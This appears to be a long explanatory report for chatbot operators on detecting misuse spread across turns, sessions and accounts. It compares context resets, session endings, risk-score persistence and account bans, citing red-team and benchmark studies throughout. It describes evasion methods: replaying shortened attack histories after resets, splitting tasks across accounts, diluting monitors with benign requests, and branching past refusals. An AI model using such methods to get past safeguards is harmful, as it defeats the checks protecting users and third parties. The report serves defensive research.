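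Training on four types instead of two raised CRA-Net's average from 0.384 to 0.586 on the three types included in both tests. Its overall average after training on four types was 0.628, but that figure includes role-play and padding, which the smaller test did not.

Adding examples of a new attack can also make a detector worse at finding others. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful ones with examples of an attack that MTK nearly always missed on Llama-3. Its detection rate for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average rate for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced that average from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the added attack.

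### Attackers who learn from the detector

Most of these tests use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Hu and colleagues leave attackers who try to evade the detector to future work. Mishra and colleagues describe three tests of evasion and cite them in support of their claims, but give no results for them.

Brown and colleagues ran a much harder test. Their monitor scores each request, groups it with similar earlier ones and uses a language model to judge suspicious groups. Six people with full access to the monitor and its scores attacked successive versions over two months. They tried to make a capable model complete hacking tasks, in 2,985 sessions and more than 100,000 attacks.

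The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker split a task into steps within one conversation, but with only 29 sessions, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to deceive the monitor. Brown and colleagues give no comparable totals for two other strategies and no false positive rate for the exercise. They conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

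The exercise also exposed a problem for innocent users. Doubtful examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false positives, so the researchers changed how it selects evidence. Discarding evidence too soon is also risky. Some of the same researchers had shown in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) that an adaptive attacker could defeat a detector that considered only a user's recent requests. A version that kept the most suspicious requests, however old, was harder to defeat.

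Results for other session-level guards are mixed. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) cites earlier work that found them substantially vulnerable to adaptive attacks such as X-Teaming, but the language-model judge built by Ma and colleagues stopped nearly all X-Teaming attacks on two small models.

### What an uncertain flag can justify

If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a conversation flagged by Corll's detector has a 7% chance of being one. Under the simple halting rule, which compares expected harms, ending the conversation then makes sense only if a missed attack is more than 13 times as bad as wrongly stopping a customer. That might be true of a chatbot that could reveal how to make a weapon, but it is hardly true of a sales bot that might write a free Python script.

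*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) likewise argues that acceptable precision depends on the drawbacks of intervening and the harm prevented. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share of cases. For example, the lead bot could check a session's risk score before it states a price or makes a promise, and ignore the score when it answers questions about opening hours.

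A stricter filter is a reasonable first response because most innocent people would barely notice it. Suppose a second detector examines only the flagged conversations, catches 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. Of the original million conversations, 817 attacks and 599 innocent conversations would remain flagged, which raises precision from 7% to 58%. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A second phrase detector would probably flag the same novelists, so the second check should use different evidence, such as whether the chatbot's proposed answer is harmful.

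Human review is practical for a small operator. At the same rates, the lead bot's 1,000 monthly sessions would produce about 13 flags, which someone could read in under half an hour at two minutes each. A service with a million conversations would need about 430 hours. Review also means reading the private conversations of many innocent people. It usually comes too late to stop an answer, so it is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to ban an account.

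Mishra and colleagues recommend escalating from a warning to added friction and then to stricter rules, and ending the session only if the risk persists. But someone writing a long role-play story can also produce a persistently high score, so an operator should have separate evidence before ending a session, such as a harmful proposed answer or a reviewer's judgment.

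## What does a context reset do, compared with ending the session?

When attacks are rare, most flagged conversations are harmless, so an operator needs a response that hinders attackers without driving customers away. A context reset looks like a good compromise because it removes earlier turns that may have made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while letting the user keep chatting. Ending the session is stricter, but the user can usually open a new one immediately.

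An intervention can change what the model reads, what the detector keeps on record and whether the user may continue. The operator can choose each separately, because its software assembles the model's input and can store its own copy of the conversation for the detector.

| Intervention | What the model reads next | What the detector keeps | May the user continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the user | Everything so far, plus the warning | The full score | Yes |
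| Verbal instruction to ignore earlier turns | Everything so far, plus the instruction | The full score | Yes |
| Neutral summary | A short account in place of the earlier turns | Operator's choice | Yes |
| Truncation | Only the turns that the software keeps | Operator's choice | Yes |
| Full deletion | The system prompt and the new message | Operator's choice | Yes |
| Ending the session | Nothing more in this session | Often nothing, unless the operator saves it | Only in a new session |
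| Timed cooldown | Everything so far, once the pause is over | The full score, or a faded one | After the pause |

Telling the model to disregard earlier turns doesn't truly reset the context, because those turns stay in the input. A cooldown doesn't reset it either, so an attacker who waits ten minutes can resume with every earlier concession still in the history.

After a true reset, the user still sees the whole conversation on screen, but the model no longer receives it. The chatbot will seem to have lost its memory unless the operator explains the reset, but an attacker who reads that explanation learns which message set off the detector.

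### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether a model returns to normal after a user pushes it toward a wrong answer and then stops. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were each tested on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two collections, one about common misconceptions and one with harder questions from many fields.

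For every question, Shnaidman picked a wrong answer in advance. A simulated user argued for it over several turns, starting with a mild suggestion and ending with strong insistence. Shnaidman then applied one of several remedies and asked the question again. The measure was how much more probability the model gave to the wrong answer $w$ than it did with no earlier conversation:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w).$$

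The smallest model, for example, assigned the wrong answers to the harder questions an average probability of 0.09 in a clean conversation and 0.93 under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the pressure, the probability was still 0.73.

A pair counted as restored only if it met five conditions, including a gap of at most 0.025 in either direction and accuracy no more than one percentage point below the clean level.

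| Remedy | Earlier turns in the input | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | All | 2 |
| User admits that the claim was wrong | All | 2 |
| System message warns about the pressure | All | 2 |
| Model has to check its own answer | All | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the task from the facts | Replaced | 12 |
| Truncation of all the pressure turns | None | 14 |
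| Full deletion | None | 14 |

The perfect results for truncation and deletion are unsurprising, since both leave the model with almost the same input as the clean conversation. The contrast between verbal remedies and summaries is more informative, but the strict pass mark hides that verbal remedies often helped. On the questions about misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.93 under pressure to 0.11 after a verbal reset, only 0.01 above its clean level. Across all 14 pairs, the average gap after a verbal reset was 0.30.

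Shnaidman also removed the pressure bit by bit in five pairs where it had left a large effect:

| Turns removed | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.462 |
| The strongest pressure turn | 0.408 |
| The medium and strong turns | 0.278 |
| All pressure turns | 0.001 |

Removing the strongest turn barely helped, and the mildest pressure alone preserved 60% of the effect. These results suggest that deleting only the message with the highest risk score, and keeping the rest of the conversation, would achieve little.

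The experiment tested small models on false factual claims, not misuse. A model that leans toward a wrong answer about toads isn't breaking a safety rule, and larger models may follow an instruction to disregard earlier turns more reliably. The history also included the model's own answers under pressure, so Shnaidman can't separate the user's influence from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself. This matters less to an operator, because deleting the turns removes both influences.

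Keeping the history may work better if the operator adds something useful to it. When Shnaidman left all the pressure in place but added trusted evidence about the question, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. That evidence came from the answer key, which no live chatbot has. Lei and colleagues' reminder to focus on the system prompt is closer to what an operator could do, and it often worked. Unlike a verbal reset, it told the model what to do instead of only what to disregard.

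Replacing a chat's context with a summary removes an attack only if the summary leaves it out. A faithful summary of Chris Bakke's chat with the car dealer's bot would include his instruction about binding offers, which would then survive the reset. Shnaidman's summaries left out the user's advocacy and included an instruction not to treat any user claim as verified. In a live chat, another language model would probably write the summary, and it would have to read the attacker's text.

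Summaries can also carry over a precedent. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company's published instructions for one of its chat models, requires the model to judge the conversation as a whole and stop if it amounts to a weapon design or an attack plan. This applies even if a summary of an earlier session shows the model already helping, because "past assistance is not authorization".

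### How much of the conversation an attacker has to rebuild

A reset forces an attacker to build up the context again. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of it an attack really needs. They took successful automated attacks of up to five turns, dropped the earliest user messages and sent the remaining ones, word for word, in a new conversation. The chatbot wrote new replies. If $v$ is the score of the original attack, $\tilde v_k$ the score when only the last $k$ messages are sent, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, the number of messages needed is

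$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \epsilon\}.$$

In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the attack needed 51% of its messages on average, or between two and three. Two-turn attacks needed an average of 73% with one attack method and 68% with another. Since a two-turn attack needs either one message or both, the last message was enough by itself in 54% of cases with the first method and 64% with the second.

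The true requirement may be somewhat higher, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a shortened attack that succeeded by luck would count as sufficient. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the runs to get more robust estimates. They also stress that replaying an attack is different from discovering it, since the early turns may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later.

Still, a reset only briefly delays an attacker who already has messages that work. At one message every five minutes, they can rebuild a five-turn attack from its last three messages in 15 minutes. An attacker who is still searching for working messages keeps what they have learned about which wordings fail.

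Software that runs out of context space usually drops the oldest turns. This would remove a planted instruction like Bakke's, but gradual escalation still worked when Wei and colleagues removed the oldest messages. To counter it, an operator would have to cut the recent turns as well.

In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues gave attacks that had failed after five turns another five. The attacks resumed from one of three places, and the table shows how many percentage points each choice added to the success rate, averaged over six models:

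| Where the attack resumed | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the failed conversation | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| At its most promising turn, with all the history up to that turn | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| At the same turn, in a new conversation with the shortest sufficient history | 17.4 | 19.2 |

Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming reached a total success rate of 33.9% when it started from the shortened history and 22.0% when it started from the failed conversation. The failed turns apparently made the attack less likely to succeed, so an operator who deletes them may be helping the attacker.

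That conclusion needs some caution because the attacker chose which parts of the history to keep, while an operator's reset might erase all of it. The attacker also had to send extra messages to find the shortest history, and some of the gain may come from those tries.

Some safety rules rely on failed turns, which is another reason to think those turns protect the chatbot. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes a rule that once Claude Fable 5.1 has declined to reproduce lyrics, it keeps declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic likewise tells Claude Opus 5 to treat the rest of a conversation with extreme caution after a child-safety refusal. If a reset deletes the refusal, the model can't detect that the rule applies. The operator can fix this by adding a line to the new context that records what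 the chatbot refused and why.

### After the chatbot has complied once

A reset should help most if the chatbot has already given a harmful answer, because that answer may make the next one easier to get. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MTJ-Bench, to examine this in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*. (They are not the Yang and colleagues whose retry curve Corll used.) They attacked 15 models from 2024 or earlier with 320 harmful requests, using four single-prompt methods. If an attack worked, they asked eleven plain follow-up questions about the same subject, such as a request for more evidence or an explanation of one step.

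On average, the models gave harmful answers to between 53% and 65% of these follow-ups, depending on the method used for the opening attack. Rates ranged from 10% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 93% for Mistral 7B. A user who has jailbroken a weak model can often continue the topic without another jailbreak.

The evidence is weaker when the follow-up questions change the subject. Yang and colleagues also asked ten unrelated harmful questions after each opening attack, whether or not it had worked, and the models answered 20% to 29% of them on average. If their percentages all refer to the same set of follow-ups, between a third and a half of those answers came after a failed opening attack, so earlier compliance can't explain them. Some of the models may answer many harmful questions anyway, and the main results don't include the same questions asked in a fresh conversation.

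The figures for longer conversations have a similar problem. Two Llama 2 models answered fewer than 4% of unrelated questions at turn 2, but between 67% and 80% at turns 3 to 5. The later figures apparently count only conversations in which the model had already answered at turn 2. The attack had worked unusually well in those conversations, so high rates would be likely even if compliance didn't build up from turn to turn.

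For an operator, the most important follow-ups are those on the same topic, because people naturally ask for more detail. Deleting the harmful answer from the history forces the user to jailbreak the model again to get that detail. This takes about 20 messages each time if the jailbreak works once in 20 tries, but only one if it always works.

### Should the risk score survive the reset?

A reset can make the model less likely to comply with a harmful request, but it doesn't change what the user wants. Suppose there is a 42% chance that a user is an attacker and a 30% chance that the model would give an attacker the next harmful answer. The chance of harm is 0.42 × 0.30, or 12.6%. If a reset cuts the model's chance of complying to 5%, the chance of harm falls to 2.1%. An operator who ends sessions when the chance of harm is above 5% could let this one continue, although the user is still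 42% likely to be an attacker.

Deleting the score along with the context discards that suspicion and gives an attacker a clean record. The visitor from the earlier CUSUM example, whose total reached 1.2 when the alarm level was 1.0, shows what is at stake. Each further message with a score of 0.5 adds 0.4, and each harmless one subtracts 0.1:

| What the operator does with the score | Score after the reset | Suspicious messages before the next alarm | Harmless messages that would still set off an alarm |
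|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Halves it | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps it | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |

If a reset deletes the risk score, the visitor can send two more suspicious messages after every reset without consequences, and an attack may need only two or three to succeed. Resetting the context at each alarm only divides the attack into short sessions.

An operator can also erase the risk score by accident when the software removes turns from the context. A detector that calculates its score from the turns in the current request can no longer count the removed ones. Yohann's proxy stores scores separately, but if it has to identify a session by its first messages, removing those messages would give the same visitor a new identifier and a score of zero.

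Losing the earlier turns matters most when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The user has already copied the earlier answers, so resetting the model's context doesn't take them away. But a detector like TurnGate, which checks whether the answers so far add up to something harmful, can't do so if it receives only the turns since the reset. The operator should therefore give the detector the full conversation even if the model gets a shortened one.

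Keeping the score can also harm innocent users, because one scoring mistake can lead to repeated alarms. In the table, a user whose harmless messages had wrongly raised the score to 1.2 would set off two more alarms by asking about opening hours. Corll's formula would be harsher if it kept its evidence. A novelist whose four role-play messages scored 0.95 would then have five harmless messages blocked before the sixth got through.

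A reset can also make an innocent person look guilty. After the chatbot's context is cleared, a customer will repeat the question and probably reword it. This looks like probing to a detector that still has the earlier messages.

One partial remedy is to keep the score but let only a new suspicious message set off another alarm. This would spare the customer who asks about opening hours and still catch the attacker at the next attempt. It wouldn't help the novelist, whose next role-play message would also count as suspicious. Halving the score has much the same effect in this example, and also lets it fall to zero after six harmless turns. Nobody seems to have tested which option works best on real conversations.

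### Turn caps on Bing Chat

An operator can also reset every conversation after a fixed number of turns, without using a detector. In February 2023, Microsoft announced in its blog post *The new Bing & Edge* that it was limiting its Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start again. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, that most people found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

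Microsoft set Bing's chat limits to improve the chatbot's behavior, not to stop attackers. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, Bing had gone off topic or given rude responses in long conversations. The limits caused a backlash on social media. Five days after setting them, Microsoft wrote that it had been responding to "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day.

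A cap like this would be a poor defense against slow misuse. Most of the successful Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar studied would fit into one session, and both versions of the limit also allowed ten full sessions a day. The cap still interrupted everyone who needed a longer conversation, which amounts to a false alarm for each of them.

### How Claude ends conversations

Anthropic's conversation-ending feature is much more selective. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps in rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. It developed the feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare. The company was highly uncertain whether AI models have interests that matter morally, but considered the feature a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress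 when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic also said the feature had broader relevance to safeguards.

Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or if the user asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat if users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exception matters for any chatbot that can end sessions, because a person in crisis may send messages that a detector scores as dangerous.

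The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to trigger the conversation-ending feature when it was new. The model continued the conversation. That is only one attempt, but it fits Anthropic's statement that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature.

The feature still appears to exist, though its rules have become harder to find. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the models should think and behave, that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users. In September 2026, Willison compared the published system prompts of two newer models. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to end a conversation after a single warning if a user mistreated it, but the prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, its answer described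 similar rules in a part of its instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. That answer is the only evidence for them. The November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention the feature either.

The feature has two large gaps as protection against slow misuse. The model uses it after repeated refusals, but a successful Crescendo attack may never trigger a refusal, so the model would not end the chat. The feature could stop somebody who keeps rewording a refused request, but only in that one conversation.

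The other gap is deliberate. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there on a new branch. Anthropic allows editing so that people don't lose important long-running conversations, but an attacker can use it to return to a point before the refusals with the useful groundwork intact. The benefit to an attacker is probably small. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, returning to the most promising turn with its full history worked slightly better than continuing the conversation when the attack was X-Teaming, and no better when it was ActorBreaker.

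### Lost work and protection gained

If the operator keeps no record, ending a session and deleting its whole context leave an attacker in nearly the same position. In both cases the model starts afresh and the risk score is zero. If the session ends, the attacker also has to open a new one.

A permanent refusal can still matter within a single conversation. When Ma and colleagues removed it from their system, a few more X-Teaming attacks succeeded, but most of the protection came from refusing dangerous messages one at a time.

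The difference between a reset and ending the session is much larger for an innocent user. At one attack per thousand conversations, Corll's detector would flag about 13 innocent conversations for every attack it caught. If ending the session makes each of those users repeat ten minutes of work, they lose more than two hours in total per attack caught. If a reset with a good summary takes each of them one minute, they lose 13 minutes. These times are invented, but the ratio is plausible for a customer who has explained a complicated problem. Somebody who has spent an afternoon editing a report with the chatbot would lose far more.

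Some responses to misuse preserve the conversation. Anthropic sends some requests to its Fable models to Claude Opus 5 instead, so the user keeps the conversation and still gets an answer. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests. Because a mistake only means the user gets a somewhat weaker answer, Anthropic can set the trigger this cautiously. An operator can also withhold one harmful answer and leave everything else as it is.

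Resets suit the lead bot because it needs to remember very little. Its software can store the visitor's name, contact details, budget and product in separate fields, then rebuild the context from them after an alarm. This resembles the reconstruction from facts that restored 12 of Shnaidman's 14 pairs. A planted instruction could survive in a field for free-text notes, but not in one for a phone number. The visitor loses some detail but doesn't have to start again, and the firm keeps the lead.

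The operator could then keep the risk score, add a note to the new context about any refusal, and end the session only if suspicious messages continue after the reset. A chatbot that could reveal how to make a weapon needs a stricter rule, because even one more answer may be too many. It should withhold answers as soon as the risk justifies doing so. Before ending the session, it could let the user download the conversation, without any harmful answers, so that a false alarm doesn't destroy hours of work.

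## What if the user starts again in a new session or account?

Unless the operator has saved the risk score, the detector starts each new session with no record of the user's earlier behavior. It can therefore stop most misuse sessions and still fail to stop a user who keeps starting new ones.

### The arithmetic of restarting

Suppose a detector stops each attack session in time with probability 0.9, every session it misses succeeds, and tries are independent. By the same formula as for reworded requests, the chance that at least one of $n$ sessions succeeds is

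$$1-0.9^n,$$

which is 41% for five sessions and 90% for 22. Even with a detector that stops 99% of sessions, the attacker has an even chance of success within 69.

If the operator can link sessions to one user, it can ban that user after a certain number of stopped sessions. A ban after the first stop limits the attacker's chance of ever succeeding to 10%, however many sessions they had planned. But an innocent user with many sessions will eventually cause a false alarm. The last column below assumes a false positive rate of 1.2% per session, also independent:

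| Ban after | Attacker succeeds before the ban | Innocent user banned within 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stopped session | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 19% | 34% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.7% |

In practice, neither repeated attacks nor false alarms are independent. The same attack will often fail for the same reason each time, though an attacker who learns from each stop may do better than the formula predicts. False alarms cluster on people such as role-play writers, who would reach five false alarms much sooner than the table suggests. An operator can reduce the trade-off by starting a flagged user's next session with a higher risk score instead of counting each flag toward a ban.

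### A task with no suspicious session

A rule that bans users after a certain number of stopped sessions may miss someone who splits a task into parts that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a chatbot at each step of recruitment. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might. The harm lay in how they combined the answers outside the chatbot.

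Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much new sessions help such a user. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary device, and presented each task in three ways. An attempt succeeded if the results met at least half of the items on a checklist:

| How the model received the task | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All parts in one message | 18.7% |
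| One part per turn in the same session | 26% |
| Each part in a new session | 37.4% |

Refusals also caused fewer of the failures when each part of the task had its own session. But splitting the task made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. A different pass mark would have changed all three figures.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers tried to detect misuse from a user's history before chatbots became common. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector meant to protect online image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a picture slightly, sending it, checking the label and repeating this thousands of times. The detector compared each new picture with the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and the service would cancel the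 account if they were too alike. The threshold would have flagged 0.1% of ordinary training pictures.

The attacks still worked, but an attacker who did nothing to avoid detection would have lost at least 200 accounts on average to produce one misleading picture. The most effective evasion altered every picture so that it looked unlike the others. It succeeded 76% of the time and would have used up 97 accounts. An attacker with one account could instead wait for old pictures to drop out of the record, but Chen and colleagues calculated that with a 100-hour record, the attack would take over a year.

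This protection depends on accounts being hard to get. *Blacklight* (2020) pointed out that a persistent attacker could use several, and its detector compared pictures across all accounts. It rejected similar pictures instead of banning users, and it stopped every attack in its original tests. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers could learn from the rejections how similar two pictures could be. Using this information raised attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four such defenses, including *Blacklight*.

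Refusals and bans give attackers the same kind of information. A detector that needs 50 similar requests would never catch an attacker who succeeds on the fourteenth. Counting only refused requests helps. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests the chatbot has already denied, which it calls a strong indicator of repeated jailbreak attempts. This can miss a task split across several requests, because the parts may not resemble each other and the chatbot may never refuse one.

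### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

The paper by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues is a retitled version of the June 2025 benchmark on covert adversaries. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that strong models could answer but safety-trained ones refused, and that weak models got wrong. In the attack, a weak model without safeguards splits a question into harmless-looking ones, sends them to a strong model and uses the replies to work out an answer.

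GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The weak model got 50.6% right when GPT-5 helped with the parts, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. GPT-5's help added only about 20 percentage points, because the weak model got about 30% right when it answered the parts itself. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

Single requests gave little indication of misuse. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 when distinguishing parts of refused questions from parts of similar questions that chatbots readily answer, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

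The user-level monitor takes up to 400 past requests from one account, selects the 30 that seem most harmful, and passes them to a model to judge together. The AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained guard as judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model.

An attacker can still weaken the monitor by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones. These are the precision figures at thresholds that catch 90% of attacks:

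| Share of the attacker's requests that are harmful | Each request judged alone | The 30 most suspicious judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

More than four in five of the monitor's flags were wrong even when one request in ten was harmful, though Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues credit it with holding its precision as harmful requests become rarer. The last row is also suspicious. If the histories again had at most 400 requests, an attacker in that row had at most a 10% chance of having sent even one harmful request. In that case, the monitor can't have recognized 90% of such users from what they wrote, and 17.4% may be little more than the share of attackers in the test.

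### Magnet's inventory of capabilities

Isak and Dressman argue that a defender should track what users say they want separately from what they have obtained, because anyone can claim to be a student or a web designer. Their detector, Magnet, covers the second part and records what the chatbot has actually given each user. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session $j$, a language model reads only the chatbot's output and fills in a list $v_j$ with a 1 for each component the session produced and a 0 for the rest. The user's inventory combines these lists:

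$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n.$$

A user's inventory marks a component as 1 if it was 1 in any session. Suppose phishing has three components: a copied login page, a deceptive email and instructions for hosting the page. A user who gets the page on Monday, the email on Wednesday and the instructions on Friday has the lists (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which combine to (1,1,1). Magnet flags a user whose inventory contains at least a chosen share of the components for any one attack. A reviewer can then see exactly which components triggered the flag.

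The test had 336 cases, with innocent material from WildChat and from failed attack attempts. Isak and Dressman give no false positive rates, but their percentages match a test with 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases exactly, which gives the last column:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 0.61 | 1.8% |
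| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% | 0.82 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 0.84 | 3.6% |

Looking across sessions clearly helps. Magnet's design matters less, since by these counts it caught only five more attacks than the 20-message detector. If one user in a thousand were an attacker, Magnet would flag about 48 innocent users for every attacker it caught.

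An attacker can flood the record with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, and the 20-message detector's fell from 59% to 43%. In theory, copies shouldn't affect Magnet at all, because repeating a component adds nothing to the inventory. The drop in Magnet's recall probably comes from inconsistent judgments by the model that fills in the lists.

The more serious problem is that the inventory never shrinks. A freelance web developer may build login pages, write password-reset emails and put sites online for years, and eventually have every component of a phishing attack. If each innocent session has a 1% chance of producing any given component, a user has about a 65% chance of having all three after 200 sessions. An operator could let components expire or require them to fit together, for example by naming the same company, but Isak and Dressman test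 neither.

Magnet also detects only attacks whose components an expert has listed, and the study covers two such attacks. The study assumes that the attacker uses a single account and doesn't try to evade the detector.

### Several accounts

An attacker who opens a new account for every session needs ten accounts on average to succeed against the 90% detector. If each account requires a new phone number at five dollars (an invented price), success costs about 50 dollars. That might discourage a prankster, but not a criminal who expects to earn thousands. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would raise the price, and that switching between new accounts may look unusual.

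Another approach is to compare requests across all accounts. A monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues does this by grouping similar requests. They tested it on hacking exercises that one program had split among many helpers, each appearing to the service as a separate user. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the other caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.5%.

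The grouping also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. But during the two-month exercise in which people tried to defeat the monitor, some kept related requests out of the same group by renaming files or changing their vocabulary. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues then changed the monitor to search several neighboring groups.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why no way of grouping requests can completely solve the problem. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of ordinary code. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the pieces into something harmful. The service's records are identical in both cases, so a detector that relies on them cannot distinguish between the two.

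If nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's requests from innocent ones for the same code, the best defense is to block one necessary part of each harmful task. When attackers get one try per part, the lowest success rate a defender can force on them is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of innocent requests the defender is willing to block and $D$ is the number it would have to block to disrupt every task. One of Sun and colleagues' examples has 91 tasks with 365 parts in total, and one innocent request for each part. Disrupting every task means blocking one innocent request per task, so $D$ is 91, or 25% of the innocent requests. A defender who blocks only 1% of them leaves attackers with a success rate of 96%.

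Real detectors did no better. Sun and colleagues allowed each to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The best practical detector that stayed within both limits on the main test still let 97.6% of tasks succeed. An adaptation of the grouping monitor blocked almost nothing.

Blocking new accounts may help if innocent users ask from established accounts and attackers use new ones. In the most favorable case, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same code. But when attackers could retry each part once, their success rate rose to 37%, and with sixteen tries it reached 92%.

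Brown, Bhargav and colleagues probably got better results because their innocent traffic consisted of ordinary coding and web tasks, while Sun and colleagues deliberately included thousands of innocent requests for the same code the attackers needed. A grouping monitor should therefore work best against tasks whose parts few other people request. It would be weak against phishing, because many people need login pages.

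### Shared accounts and anonymous visitors

Several people can also share one account. Sun and colleagues tested a detector with perfect information about which piece of code each request would provide. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no innocent requests but also stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for each piece. A single record for all accounts let it stop every attack, but it then blocked 22% of innocent requests for the same code.

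When a family or office shares a login, everyone's questions go into one record. That record might combine one person's chemistry homework with another's questions about fireworks, even though neither person has both sets of answers. A ban would also lock out everyone who uses the account.

Most visitors to a sales page have no account. The lead bot could recognize a returning browser by a cookie, a small identifier that the site stores on the visitor's device, but the visitor can delete it. Network addresses change, and a whole office may share one. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and login tokens, which are harder to spread over many accounts, but a free sales chat usually has no payment or login. The bot does ask for a phone number, but an attacker can invent one. The operator therefore has to assume that an attacker can always start again, and should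 make sure that a successful session gains the attacker little.

### What companies do with accounts

The large developers can do more, because most of their users log in or pay. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign in which attackers used its coding assistant, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations. As Brown, Bhargav and colleagues recount, a separate program had divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent or even defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts involved. Account-level enforcement can therefore work against a split task, although in this case the attackers had already reached their targets.

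Such investigations need records. According to Anthropic's privacy page for consumers, the company keeps messages and replies for up to two years, and safety scores for up to seven, if its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy. The same periods apply to its business products, where it deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has also required all prompts and outputs of its most capable models to be kept for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. This includes conversations that no detector has flagged, which matters for a split task because its parts may look harmless when they arrive.

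### Are long records worth keeping?

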